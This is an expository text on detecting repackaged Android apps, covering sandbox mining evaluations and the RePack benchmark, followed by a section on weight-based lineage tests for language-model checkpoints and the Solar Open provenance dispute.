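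Sandbox mining began as a way to protect phone users. A sandbox is an environment that restricts what a program can do. Konrad Jamrozik and colleagues built BoxMate, which tests an app automatically, records the sensitive functions it calls and from then on blocks all the others. Jamrozik (2018) argues that malicious behaviour either appears during testing, where it can't do any damage, or gets blocked later. The first evaluation of BoxMate found few false alarms in 18 typical uses of 12 harmless apps, but it included no malware.

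### How the comparison works

In 2018 Bao, Le and Lo, in *Mining Sandboxes*, tested whether the same idea could detect repackaged malware. Their method has four steps:

1. A program inserts code into both apps that logs every call to a sensitive function. Bao and colleagues used an existing list of 97 such functions.
2. An automated test tool runs the original app on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. It taps buttons and moves between screens as a user might. The functions it triggers form the permitted set, P.
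3. The same tool runs the suspected copy for the same length of time, which gives a second set, C.
4. The program removes everything in P from C. If anything remains, it raises an alarm.

In symbols, there is an alarm if C \ P is not empty, where the backslash means "without the members of".

One of their pairs was a text messaging app and a malicious copy. The original called a single sensitive function, loadDataWithBaseURL, which displays web content inside the app. The copy called that function and three others:

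- WakeLock.acquire, which can keep the phone awake so that the app can work in the background
- getDeviceId, which reads the phone's identification number
- getSubscriberId, which reads the number that identifies the subscriber to the mobile network.

These three aren't in the permitted set, so the copy raises an alarm. If the payload had only used loadDataWithBaseURL to display advertisements, there would have been no alarm.

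An alarm shows that the copy did something new during the test, which isn't necessarily harmful. If a volunteer added a local weather forecast to the messaging app, the call that reads the phone's location would raise an alarm too. The method also needs the original app, so a market would first have to find it, for example with one of the similarity detectors described earlier.

### The first results

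Bao and colleagues tested 102 pairs from Li and colleagues' collection of piggybacked apps. They ran each app for one minute with each of five test tools. DroidBot, which builds a map of an app's screens as it explores them, detected the most copies, 68 of the 102 (67%). The other four tools each detected between 48 and 54, and all five together detected 77 (75.5%). In another experiment, with ten other pairs and an hour of testing per app, the five tools together detected eight copies.

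The researchers assumed that every copy was malicious and counted every alarm as a success. A program that raised an alarm for every copy would have scored 100%, so these results don't show whether the method can distinguish malicious copies from harmless ones.

Some of the test tools' detections did not depend on running the apps. DroidFax, the program that inserted the logging code, also searched the apps' code for sensitive calls without running it, and added what it found to the results. *Exploring the Use of Static and Dynamic Analysis to Improve the Performance* (da Costa, Medeiros and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on 96 of the 102 pairs. It included a dummy test tool called Joker, which never ran the apps but was still credited with detecting 42 copies. DroidBot detected 73 copies with the results of DroidFax's code search and 61 without them. Humanoid, a tool that imitates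 how people use apps, fell from 56 to 27 when those results were removed.

### A test with forty times as many pairs

*Scaling Up*, by da Costa, Medeiros and colleagues, reported a much larger evaluation at the programming conference ECOOP in 2025. They argued that 102 pairs were too few to show how the method would perform on other malware. They also objected that earlier studies hadn't checked whether each copy was malicious, or whether the results depended on its malware family or its similarity to the original. When they looked up the 102 copies on VirusTotal, only 69 were flagged by at least two antivirus products. About half of those 69 belonged to one family, Kuguo.

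For the new dataset, they combined 15,297 pairs from the RePack collection, which stops at 2018, with 1,190 newer pairs from AndroMalPack. They removed apps that DroidFax couldn't process, that caused errors during analysis or that wouldn't install on the emulator. They also removed 661 pairs in which VirusTotal identified the original as malware, because the method assumes that the original is safe. This left 4,076 pairs, about a quarter of the initial number. Some malware crashes deliberately in a test environment, so the removed apps may have included some of the hardest cases.

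The team ran every app three times with DroidBot, for three minutes each time. They counted a copy as malware if at least two antivirus products flagged it, which was true of 2,895 copies (71%).

| | Earlier dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 102 | 4,076 |
| Malicious copies detected | 63 | 1,175 |
| Malicious copies missed | 7 | 1,720 |
| False alarms | 6 | 220 |
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.84 |
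| Recall | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| F1 score | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The method missed most of the malware in the new dataset. The F1 score stayed at 0.53 or 0.54 whether one, five or ten antivirus products had to flag an app for it to count as malware.

An F1 score of 0.54 makes the method look better than it was. Since 71% of the copies were malicious, flagging every copy would have given a precision of 0.71, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.83. On the earlier dataset, flagging every copy would have scored about 0.81, so sandbox mining did better than that rule there but much worse on the larger dataset. It was still more likely to flag malicious copies than others, flagging about 41% of the former and 19% of the latter.

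### The families behind the misses

Two families of adware, gappusin and revmob, accounted for almost three quarters of the misses. The method missed 1,170 of the 1,337 gappusin samples in the new dataset (87.5%) and 92 of the 207 revmob samples (44%). The earlier dataset had only one gappusin sample and no revmob samples, so it couldn't have revealed the problem.

da Costa and colleagues report that recall rises to 0.72 without these two families, but their own counts give 893 detections out of 1,351, or 0.66. On either figure, the method still did much worse than on the earlier dataset, so the two families explain only part of the drop.

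The researchers also found that the method did worse when the copy closely resembled the original. They sorted the pairs into ten groups by code similarity, leaving out the harmless copies the method had correctly passed. It was right in 26.5% of cases in the group with an average similarity of 0.99, compared with 77% in the group averaging 0.56. A payload of a few lines has less room for new sensitive calls than a large one. But the average similarity was about 0.9 in both datasets, so similarity probably doesn't explain much of the difference between them.

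Gappusin made up 46% of the malware in the new dataset, an even larger share than DroidKungFu had in the Genome collection. Most of the dataset's copies came from Anzhi, an unofficial app market. In a market with less gappusin, sandbox mining would probably detect more than 40% of the malware, though the results without gappusin and revmob suggest it would still miss about a third.

### Payloads that use only permitted calls

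To find out why sandbox mining missed so many gappusin samples, the team took apart 30 of them. None requested a new permission. In 29, the malware writer had altered the same method in an advertising component called AdReciver, apparently so that it would download a different version of a file called data.apk. One of the 30 copies shared 3,205 identical methods with its original and differed in only two.

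Both versions showed advertisements in the same way, but the copy contained more calls to the advertising code and got its advertisements from different sources. It needed no sensitive functions beyond those the original already used. Like other update attacks, it could do the rest through code it downloaded. The researchers conclude that neither a longer test nor a better test tool would have exposed these samples.

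The 2021 study found an even smaller change in one copy that none of the test tools detected. The copy ran exactly the same code as the original and differed only in the AdMob account number in its manifest, which determines who receives the advertising income. A simple comparison of the two manifests would have revealed the change, and da Costa and colleagues suggest adding such a check.

The revmob samples are harder to interpret. The 2025 team examined 30 that the method had missed and found no new permissions or sensitive calls in their Java code. All 30 loaded a file called libgame.so, which differed between the original and the copy in every case. The file contains native code, meaning machine code compiled from a language such as C++. The monitor doesn't record sensitive calls from native code, so it could have missed a payload there. But the researchers didn't establish what had changed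 in the file, and a different version of the same game software could also explain the difference.

### Checking how the copy uses a function

BoxMate has a stricter mode that records which user action triggers each call. Suppose the original app reads the phone's location only when the user taps "Find my nearest shop". If a copy reads it when the user opens the settings, the stricter mode raises an alarm even though the function itself is permitted. But a short test won't cover every legitimate combination of action and function, so this mode raises more false alarms.

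Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards mining comprehensive Android sandboxes*, instead tried recording arguments, the values that an app passes to a function. For a function that opens a web page, the argument is the address. Their system would raise an alarm if an app that normally contacts its developer's server contacted an unknown one. It also checks for new permissions and for unusual text in the app's saved settings.

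They compared the three versions on 25 pairs, using DroidBot for up to an hour per run. To measure false alarms, they ran each original three times, built a sandbox from two of the runs and tested it on the third.

| What the sandbox checks | Malicious copies detected | False alarms on originals |
|---|---|---|
| Function only | 16% | 9.33% |
| Function and user action | 80% | 58.67% |
| Arguments, permissions and saved settings | 80% | 5.33% |

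Web addresses and file locations contributed the most. The system's detection rate fell from 80% to 48% without them, and to 72% without permissions.

This is a large improvement, but 80% of 25 is only 20 copies. Le and colleagues measured false alarms only on repeated runs of the same app. They didn't test harmless copies that contact a different server, which might also raise alarms. The system might detect gappusin, since gappusin copies get advertisements from different sources, but nobody has reported testing the system on the larger dataset.

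The basic method detected only 16% of the copies in Le and colleagues' 25 pairs, compared with 67% when Bao and colleagues used DroidBot on 102 pairs. The studies used different malware, and Le and colleagues ran the method without DroidFax's hidden help. With so few pairs, chance could also account for some of the gap.

The 2025 study proposes monitoring network traffic, which might reveal gappusin's downloads, and sensitive calls from native code, which might show what the revmob samples do in libgame.so. The researchers didn't test either proposal.

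### Payloads that the test never reaches

A payload can also escape detection because the test tool never triggers it. It might start only after a certain date, or only on a screen that the tool doesn't open. Some malware recognises an emulator and does nothing suspicious there. Zeller (2015) acknowledged in *Mining Sandboxes*, a talk on the original technique, that testing can't rule out behaviour that hasn't yet appeared.

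This matters less when BoxMate protects a user's phone, because the sandbox stays in place after the test. If a payload in a malicious update activates a month later and calls a new function, BoxMate can still block it. A market that runs a copy for a few minutes and then approves it would miss that payload. Incomplete testing of the original app can also cause false alarms later, because a legitimate function that the tool missed will be absent from the permitted set.

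The test tools did not run most of the apps' code. In the ten-pair experiment, Monkey, which generates random taps and gestures, ran 27% of an app's methods on average, and no other tool did better. Some of the code that didn't run was probably library code that the apps never use. Different apps also needed different tools. Only Monkey triggered the extra call in the copy of a file management app, after almost an hour, and only another tool, GUIRipper, triggered the extra calls in the copy of a language-learning game, after 13 seconds.

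It's hard to tell how many misses come from poor coverage. DroidBot missed 34 of the 102 copies in the first large test. For 18 of them, it triggered no sensitive calls in either the original or the copy, which suggests that it explored little of the apps, although some may not make any such calls. For the other 16, it triggered the same calls in both versions. The payload may not have run, or it may have run and used only permitted functions.

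Longer tests may not help much, since most tools came close to their maximum coverage within a minute. Adding GUIRipper to DroidBot helped more, raising detections from 68 to 77, but also adding the other three tools brought no further gain.

Another remedy is to analyse the code without running it, so detection doesn't depend on the payload starting during a test. The 2021 study used FlowDroid, a program that traces where sensitive data can go, such as from the function that reads the phone's identification number to one that sends a text message. The researchers counted a copy as detected if it contained a path that the original lacked. FlowDroid detected 58 of the 96 copies, including four of the 18 that had escaped all the test tools, and took an average of 32 seconds per app. Together, DroidBot, DroidFax and FlowDroid detected 79 copies, or 82%.

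Sandbox mining looked much better on the dataset these 96 pairs come from than it later did on 4,076 pairs, so the 82% may also be lower on a larger set. The study also didn't measure false alarms on harmless copies. Like DR-Droid, FlowDroid can't analyse encrypted code or a payload that arrives later.

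## The RePack benchmark: how well the detectors had been tested

Sandbox mining looked reliable on 102 pairs of apps but then missed most of the malware in a set of 4,076. Few other repackaging detectors have had a second test like that. In most of the studies described so far, the people who built the detector also chose the apps and judged whether its results were correct.

In their 2018 review of the field, Li and colleagues counted how many detectors other researchers could check. They then built RePack, a public collection of original and repackaged apps that anyone could use to test a detector.

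### The review of 57 approaches

Of the 57 approaches in the review, 42 calculate how similar apps are to each other. Another five record what an app does when someone installs or runs it, five train a classifier on labelled examples, and four sort unlabelled apps into groups. The remaining one looks for marks that repackaging tools leave in an app.

The 42 similarity systems have no common measure of similarity. Thirteen use the Jaccard index, eight use one of five other standard formulas, and 21 use a formula of their own or some other measure. A score of 70 from DroidMOSS therefore doesn't mean the same as a score of 0.7 from ViewDroid.

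Only seven of the 57 papers came with a program that others could download, and four came with labelled data showing which apps were related. Nine compared their results with another system's scores, usually Androguard's. The tests ranged from fewer than 100 apps in three studies to more than a million in five.

Without shared data, researchers typically ran a new system on their own collection and inspected some of the apps it flagged. In a 2014 study, researchers checked 359 flagged apps and found no mistakes. If the sample was random and their judgement was sound, fewer than 1% of the system's flags were probably wrong. But this kind of check can't show how many copies a system misses, because nobody examines the apps it doesn't flag.

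The number of papers peaked in 2014 and then fell, although Li and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had solved the problem.

### How RePack was built

RePack draws on AndroZoo, a research collection that held more than five million apps from 13 markets at the time. Comparing every pair would have taken about 12 trillion comparisons, so Li and colleagues first narrowed the search:

1. They extracted a few features from each app that are quick to read, such as its class names, the permissions it requests and the events its components respond to.
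2. A clustering program grouped apps with similar features. It alternated between estimating which group each app belonged to and recalculating what was typical of each group.
3. Within each group, they paired apps that had different signing certificates. They treated the app with the earlier date in its bytecode file as the original.
4. They compared the methods of the two apps and kept the pair if the similarity score reached 80%.

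Even after this narrowing, the comparisons in the last step took about a month. To speed them up, the researchers replaced each statement in a method with a letter for its type, so a method with three statements might become "acc". This removes variable names, which a repackager can easily change.

The program then counts four kinds of methods. I is the number of identical methods, which have the same signature (name and data types) and the same string of letters in both apps. S is the number of similar methods, which have the same signature but different contents. N is the number of new methods, found only in the copy, and D is the number of deleted methods, found only in the original. The score is

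similarity = max{ I/(I + S + D), I/(I + S + N) }.

The original has I + S + D methods, and the copy has I + S + N. The score is therefore the share of identical methods in the original or the copy, whichever is larger.

Suppose I = 800, S = 50, D = 50 and N = 400. The original then has 900 methods and the copy has 1,250. The identical methods make up 800/900, or 0.89, of the original but only 800/1,250, or 0.64, of the copy. Because the program takes the larger value, the pair passes the 80% threshold. The repackager could add another 4,000 methods and the score would still be 0.89. DNADroid also uses the larger of two scores for this reason.

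When one app is small and consists mostly of library code, taking the larger value will match it to any bigger app that includes the same library. Li and colleagues left common libraries in the comparison and acknowledge that this may have let in false pairs. They argue that no list of libraries was complete, and that removing libraries could also remove a payload hidden in one. They published a list of the libraries in each app and a tool for removing them, so other researchers can repeat the comparison without library code.

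The score also depends on method names, so RePack will contain few copies in which a repackager has renamed the methods.

### The 15,297 pairs

RePack pairs each of 15,297 repackaged apps with one of 2,776 originals. In just over 70% of the pairs, the copy's bytecode file was larger than the original's, which suggests the repackager added code. In almost 30%, it was smaller.

The pairs are less varied than you would expect from their number. Each original has 5.5 copies on average, signed with only about 2.2 different certificates, so the same person or group probably made several of them. Some originals appear in many more pairs than others. When da Costa and colleagues prepared their dataset for sandbox mining, 919 originals caused errors, and removing them eliminated 10,612 of the 16,487 pairs, most of which came from RePack. A detector that recognises one copy of a heavily copied app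 will probably recognise the others too, so its recall depends a lot on how it handles a limited number of originals.

Three originals each had copies with more than 100 different certificates, up to 176. All three came from Google Play, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that repackagers prefer apps from the official market. But these apps may also consist mostly of code from a popular app-building tool, in which case unrelated apps made with the same tool could pass the 80% threshold.

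To check the collection, the researchers picked 100 pairs at random, ran both apps in each pair and compared their screens. In 89 pairs, the screens were the same or had a similar layout. The other 11 looked too different to confirm. Given the sample size, probably between 81% and 94% of all the pairs would pass the same check.

Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all 100 were true repackaging pairs, since the remaining 11 also shared more than 80% of their code. But every pair in RePack shares that much code, so the overlap can't confirm that any of them is repackaged. The check on screens also can't rule out apps made from the same template. In four of the five inspected pairs that the researchers describe, the two apps had different names, package names and icons. A repackager may have changed these, but they would also differ if two people had independently filled in the same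 template.

### Recall on RePack

Li and colleagues wanted to test the seven published tools on RePack but could only use Androguard, FSquaDRA and SimiDroid. CLANdroid and CodeMatch have to process a collection of apps before they can compare any, RepDroid was too difficult to set up, and FSquaDRA2 works much like FSquaDRA. The researchers counted a pair as detected if the tool gave it a score of at least 80%.

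| Tool | What it compares | Pairs tested | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimiDroid | signatures and contents of methods | 11,255 | almost 100% |
| Androguard | structure of methods | 8,078 | 86% |
| FSquaDRA | hashes of the files in the APK | 8,078 | 11% |

SimiDroid scored only seven pairs below 80%, but the table excludes the 4,042 of 15,297 pairs on which it failed to finish. A market would miss a copy if the detector crashed on it, and counting these failures as misses would reduce SimiDroid's recall to about 74%. The results for Androguard and FSquaDRA come from the 8,078 pairs on which all three tools finished, so they also exclude apps that cause errors.

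The 80% threshold is strict for FSquaDRA. In the earlier example of an app with 20 files, changing three and adding two lowered its score to 0.68. A lower threshold would have helped, but even at 0.30 FSquaDRA would have missed about half of the pairs.

Li and colleagues attribute FSquaDRA's low recall to repackagers who change many of the resource files. This explanation fits their group's earlier finding about piggybacked apps. But RePack may also include pairs of unrelated apps that share library or template code but have different pictures. A low score from FSquaDRA would be correct for those pairs.

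### Testing code comparison on pairs chosen by code comparison

SimiDroid's near-perfect recall shows very little about how well it detects repackaged apps, because RePack's creators, who also helped to build SimiDroid, used almost the same method to select the pairs. *On Identifying and Explaining Similarities in Android Apps* (Li, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2019) explains that SimiDroid compares method signatures and statement types, as RePack's selection program did. SimiDroid also compares the numbers and text in the code, which may be why seven pairs fell below the threshold.

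The two programs also appear to calculate the score in the same way. For one revmob sample, da Costa and colleagues list 3,348 identical methods, six similar, 532 new and 14 deleted, and a SimiDroid score of 0.9940. RePack's formula gives 3,348/(3,348 + 6 + 14), which is also 0.9940. Testing SimiDroid on RePack therefore mostly checks whether repeating the same calculation gives the same result.

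Androguard is less closely related, but it also compares apps method by method. According to Huang (2013), it describes the control flow of each method as a string of text and uses compression to compare the strings. If two strings are alike, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. The distance between strings X and Y is

distance = [L(XY) − min(L(X), L(Y))] / max(L(X), L(Y)),

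where L is the length after compression. If two methods compress to 100 and 110 bytes separately and to 120 bytes together, the distance is 20/110, or 0.18. If they need 200 bytes together, it is 100/110, or 0.91. Androguard then bases its score on which methods match, which differ and which are new. Its 86% recall shows that two ways of comparing methods usually agree. It doesn't show how many repackaged apps Androguard would find among copies that someone had chosen in another way.

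Suppose that, of 100 real copies, 60 closely match the original in both code and resource files, 25 only in code, and 15 only in resource files. A code detector would find 85 of the copies and a resource detector 75.

A benchmark chosen by code similarity would contain only the 85 copies with matching code. The code detector's recall would be 100%, and the resource detector's would be 60/85, or 71%. If the researchers had chosen the pairs by their resource files instead, the resource detector's recall would be 100% and the code detector's would be 60/75, or 80%. Each benchmark overstates the recall of the detector that uses the same kind of similarity and understates the recall of the other.

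Li and colleagues acknowledge that choosing pairs by their methods may be unfair to detectors that work in other ways. A fairer benchmark could include copies that researchers made themselves with a range of tools, as in the earlier tests of obfuscators, because they would know these were copies without needing a similarity score. But those copies might not resemble the ones real repackagers make.

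RePack also contains no pairs of unrelated apps. Every flag therefore counts as correct and precision would always be 100%, so Li and colleagues report only recall. As in the first sandbox test, a program that flagged everything would score 100% recall. To measure false alarms, researchers would need pairs that look related but aren't copies, such as games built with the same engine or apps made from the same template.

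### When the original is missing

A detector that compares apps usually needs the original, and every pair in RePack includes an app labelled as the original. In practice, the original and the copy are often in different markets. Suppose a market has the originals of 60% of the copies uploaded to it. A detector with 86% recall on complete pairs would then find 0.60 × 0.86, or about 52%, of the copies.

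It could find a few more by matching one copy with another, as MassVet does, but only if the market already had another copy of the same app. Collecting more apps also helps, though Li and colleagues note that researchers can't easily download every app from every market.

It is also hard to check a detector's mistakes when the original app is missing. For example, the manifest classifier flagged 77 apps for which the researchers found no carrier.

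The same problem affects RePack's labels. Suppose two people separately repackage a game, and AndroZoo has both copies but not the game itself. The copies may share more than 80% of their code and have different certificates, so RePack pairs them and lists the older copy as the original. An app can also be repackaged several times in succession, so the "original" in a pair may itself be a repackaged copy.

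The 2025 sandbox study gives some idea of how often the supposed original is unsafe. VirusTotal flagged the original in 14% of the pairs that remained before da Costa and colleagues applied their final filter. Some of these originals may be piggybacked copies of clean apps that AndroZoo doesn't have. Others may have been malware from the start or been flagged by mistake.

### Which app came first

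RePack uses the date in the bytecode file to decide which app in a pair is the original, but a repackager can change that date. A false date doesn't affect the similarity score, because swapping the two apps turns new methods into deleted ones and vice versa. This swaps the two fractions in the formula but leaves the larger one the same.

Labeling the wrong app as the original does affect any analysis that relies on the label. In the earlier example, the repackager added 400 methods and deleted 50. If the date makes the copy look older, the comparison will show 50 new methods and 400 deleted ones. An analyst looking for a payload will then inspect 50 harmless methods from the original app and ignore the 400 that the repackager added.

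Sandbox mining would fail as well. It would record the piggybacked app's behaviour as permitted, including any sensitive functions the payload called during the test. The genuine app would then probably raise no alarm, and the payload would look like part of the original. A classifier trained on such pairs would learn to associate signs of repackaging with originals.

Li and colleagues describe identifying the original app as an unsolved problem. A market's own record of when it received each app would be harder for a repackager to change, but a copy may reach a particular market before the original does.

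### A detector that doesn't need the original

A detector that looks for signs of repackaging in a single app avoids both problems when it checks an upload. AndroidSOO, for example, looks at the order of the text strings in the bytecode file, because rebuilding an app can disturb that order. It could also flag a harmless translation, because a translator may rebuild the app with the same tools as a repackager.

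Li and colleagues built a classifier based on the permissions an app requests, the events its components respond to, the sensitive functions it uses and how varied its package names are. The classifier also checks whether the opening screen belongs to a different package from the rest of the app, as in the piggybacked copy of Labyrinth.

The classifier separated repackaged apps from others with an F1 score of 81%. Li and colleagues present this as a baseline for other researchers to improve on, and note that some earlier papers reported results of up to 100% but were hard to reproduce.

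As with sandbox mining, what counts as a good F1 score depends on the mix of apps in the test. About 85% of the apps in RePack are repackaged, so flagging every app would give an F1 score of 92%. In a test with equal numbers of originals and copies, flagging every app would score 67%. An F1 score also doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in a market where copies are much rarer.

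Suppose a market has 100,000 apps and 1% of them are piggybacked, which is close to the lower end of the range that PiggyApp found. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 piggybacked apps and wrongly flag 4,950 of the 99,000 others. Only 900 of its 5,850 flags, or about 15%, would be correct.

In general,

precision = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)],

where p is the share of apps that are piggybacked, r is the recall and f is the share of other apps that the detector flags by mistake. The same detector looks much better in a test with more piggybacked apps:

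| Share of apps that are piggybacked | Correct flags per 100,000 apps | False flags per 100,000 apps | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |

At a share of 1%, the detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half of its flags to be right, and to 0.1% for nine out of ten. DR-Droid's best reported rate was 2.96%, measured on only a small group of popular apps.

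A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if it reduces the number of apps a slower method has to check. Li and colleagues recommend confirming each flag by comparing the app with others. In the example, the market would have to find matches for 5,850 apps instead of 100,000. But if the original isn't available, the comparison may not be able to confirm a correct flag, so people would still need to inspect the app.

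### Later work on testing detectors

AndroZoo's *Repackaged Apps* page distributes the RePack pairs as a list, with the original app on the left and the repackaged one on the right. Each app has a hash that identifies the exact file, so research teams can be sure they are testing the same version.

Many other studies don't make this possible. *Android App Feature Extraction* (Torka and Albayrak, 2024) reviewed research on malware and app similarity from 2002 to 2022 and found that many papers neither published their data nor explained how they had collected it. One study gave the names and categories of its apps but not their versions, so someone who downloaded them later might get different code and be unable to reproduce the results.

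Other researchers have tried to compare or repeat earlier work. *A Comparative Study of Android Repackaged Apps Detection Techniques* (Zhan, Zhang and Tang, 2019) covers repackaging detectors. In the related field of malware detection, *The Illusion of Success* (Tegegn and Rubin, 2026) re-examines systems that learn from labelled apps. Tegegn and Rubin note that researchers typically report F1 scores of about 95% for such systems, and that recent work has found biases and flaws in how they are tested.

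The largest replication for repackaged apps is the sandbox study by da Costa and colleagues, who describe RePack as the leading dataset in the field. Their newer pairs come from AndroMalPack, which doesn't identify the original apps, so they found the originals using the method from the RePack paper. The newer pairs may therefore have some of RePack's biases.

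## Lineage tests: whether a checkpoint descends from its claimed base model

A repackaged app usually contains thousands of methods that exactly match the original's, but a fine-tuned model may have no weights that exactly match its base's, because further training can change all of them slightly. A lineage test therefore has to look for similarities that two models are unlikely to have unless one inherited its weights from the other or both inherited them from a common ancestor.

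Four preprints on this problem came out between February and September 2026. One compares weights, two compare outputs, and the fourth tries to tell which model is the parent and which is the child. No independent group has yet reported replicating their results.

### Why file hashes fail

A developer can publish the hash of a checkpoint so that people who download it can confirm that their copy is identical. But changing one weight changes the hash completely, so comparing hashes can't distinguish a fine-tune of the base model from an unrelated model.

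Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces* that other kinds of evidence have gaps too. A model's accompanying description is only as reliable as the person who wrote it. A watermark has to be added before release, so it can't help with models already released without one.

Thakur and Khoury count two checkpoints as related if their weights come from a common ancestor through fine-tuning, quantisation, merging or pruning (setting the least important weights to zero). They don't count distillation, in which a developer trains a new model from random weights to imitate another model's outputs. The new model may give similar answers, but it hasn't inherited any weights.

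The simplest lineage test treats each checkpoint as a long list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional to each other and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. It worked perfectly on Thakur and Khoury's ordinary test cases, but it only compares weights that are in the same position. Someone can shuffle a model's hidden units (the intermediate values inside a layer), together with the weights that lead into and out of them, without changing what the model computes. When Thakur and Khoury did this to fine-tunes from four public model families, the cosine similarity fell by 0.93 to 0.99.

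### Removing the structure that unrelated models share

Thakur and Khoury's own test isn't affected by shuffling. It uses the fact that most current language models are built from residual blocks. Each block takes a list of d numbers, calculates a correction and adds it to the list. In the part of the block that the test examines, one matrix, W_in, turns the d numbers into hidden units, and another, W_out, turns the hidden units back into d numbers. The test multiplies the two:

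M = W_out W_in

Shuffling the hidden units with a permutation matrix P changes W_in to PW_in and W_out to W_outPᵀ. Since PᵀP is the identity matrix, the product is still W_outW_in.

M has d rows and d columns. If we ignore the nonlinear step between the two matrices, each entry describes how strongly one number in the list affects the correction to another, and the diagonal entries describe how each number affects its own correction. Training makes the diagonal stand out. Thakur and Khoury found this pattern in six language model families, strong enough to work out which W_in belonged with which W_out.

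The pattern shows that somebody has trained the model, but unrelated trained models have it too. A lineage test based only on this pattern had an AUROC of 0.417. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1.

The test therefore subtracts the average of the diagonal from each diagonal entry, much as some app detectors remove common libraries before they compare code:

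R = M − (tr(M)/d) I,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal and I is the identity matrix. Suppose d is 2 and M has the rows (−3, 1) and (2, −5). The diagonal adds up to −8, so its average is −4, and R has the rows (1, 1) and (2, −1).

The test then compares the remainders layer by layer:

1. It calculates R for every block in both checkpoints and scales each one to the same length.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between each block in one checkpoint and each block in the other.
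3. It pairs up the blocks so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. It averages the similarity over the pairs.

Subtracting the shared part lowered the average similarity between independent language models from an already very low 0.027 to 0.0015. The test separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly even without this step. Shared libraries are a much bigger problem in app comparison.

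### How well the scores separate descendants from other models

To set the threshold score, Thakur and Khoury compare the reference model with independently trained models that have the same layout. A suspect counts as related if it scores higher than all of them. If the n independent models are representative, an unrelated suspect has at most a 1/(n + 1) chance of passing. That limit is 12.5% with seven models, and lowering it to 5% would take 19.

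For one of their benchmarks, they trained small language models of about 30 million weights on children's stories, then made descendants of each. These are the results for the three models they kept for the final test:

| Suspect | Pairs | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with a small set of added weights, then merged | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
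| Fine-tuned | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned (30% to 70% of weights removed) | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independent | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

No unrelated model scored above 0.004, so the AUROC was 1. The distilled models weren't very good imitations, since they agreed with their teachers only 1.4 percentage points more often than independent models did. But a better imitation trained from random weights should still score close to zero, because the test doesn't measure behaviour.

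The gap was narrower in another benchmark, which used much smaller networks that weren't language models. A descendant that had lost 85% of its weights scored 0.58, and the highest score for an unrelated model was 0.20. A threshold that works for one kind of model may therefore be wrong for another.

Thakur and Khoury also tried the test on public models, with Meta's LLaMA-2-7B as the reference. Two chat models derived from it, Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B, scored 0.995 and 0.996. CodeLlama-7B, which Meta made by training LLaMA-2-7B much further on code, scored 0.336. Seven independent models with the same layout scored almost zero. The paper reports inconsistent scores for the highest of these, OpenLLaMA-7B (0.0004 in one place and less than 0.00005 in another), but both are far below CodeLlama's score.

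The test classified all ten public models correctly. CodeLlama's score suggests that enough further training could erase the evidence of descent, but three descendants are too few to show how much training that would take.

Someone could also try to erase the evidence deliberately. Thakur and Khoury adjusted the weights of a small network to lower its score while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the original's. Performance fell by 1.5% when they brought the score down to the level of an unrelated model, and by 12% when they brought it clearly below that level. Someone hiding a stolen model would probably accept the 1.5% loss, but nobody has reported trying this attack on a large language model. Thakur and Khoury didn't test the opposite attack, raising an unrelated model's score to support a false claim of descent.

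The test needs the weights of both models, which must have the same number of blocks and the same d. Thakur and Khoury plan to release their code once a journal or conference accepts the paper, so for now other researchers would have to rebuild the test from its description.

### The dispute over Solar Open

A public dispute in January 2026 showed how a comparison can go wrong when it doesn't allow for structure that unrelated models share. The dispute was about Solar Open 100B, a language model from the South Korean company Upstage. Upstage was one of five teams in a government project to develop independent Korean models, which the teams had to train from scratch. According to KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry judges whether a model meets this requirement by evidence such as random starting weights and a complete record of training.

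On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of another Korean company, Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its model from GLM-4.5-Air, by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had compared the two models' normalisation weights, which rescale the numbers passing between layers to keep training stable. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that their cosine similarity was 96.8%, but only "in certain sections".

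At a public briefing Upstage held the next day, its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied that normalisation weights are similar in most language models. He compared Ko's method to accusing one English dictionary of copying another because both contain the same alphabet. Upstage also reported that a different measure, the Pearson correlation, showed no sign of a shared origin.

Cosine similarity can overstate how alike two models' normalisation weights are, because these weights often start at 1 and stay positive. Suppose one model has the weights (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8) and another has (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 4/4.16, or 96%, mostly because all eight numbers are close to 1. The Pearson correlation first subtracts each list's average, which leaves (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2), and comes out at exactly 0. Thakur and Khoury subtract the average of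 the diagonal for much the same reason.

A similarity of 96.8% could therefore occur between unrelated models. To use it as evidence, Ko would have needed to show that independent models usually score lower. Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, also said that cosine similarity can't establish plagiarism by itself.

Some of Upstage's other arguments were weaker. According to Digital Today, Kim said the disputed weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model and concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different. But the size of the disputed part doesn't show whether the rest differs. He also reported that the two models shared only about 80,000 vocabulary items, or 41% of Solar Open's 196,000. This is some evidence against copying, although a developer can replace a model's vocabulary and keep many of its other weights.

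The best evidence was probably the training record. Upstage showed logs and intermediate checkpoints in which the model started with a high error rate and gradually improved, as expected from random starting weights. Upstage supplied the record itself, but it would be harder to fake than a description of the model.

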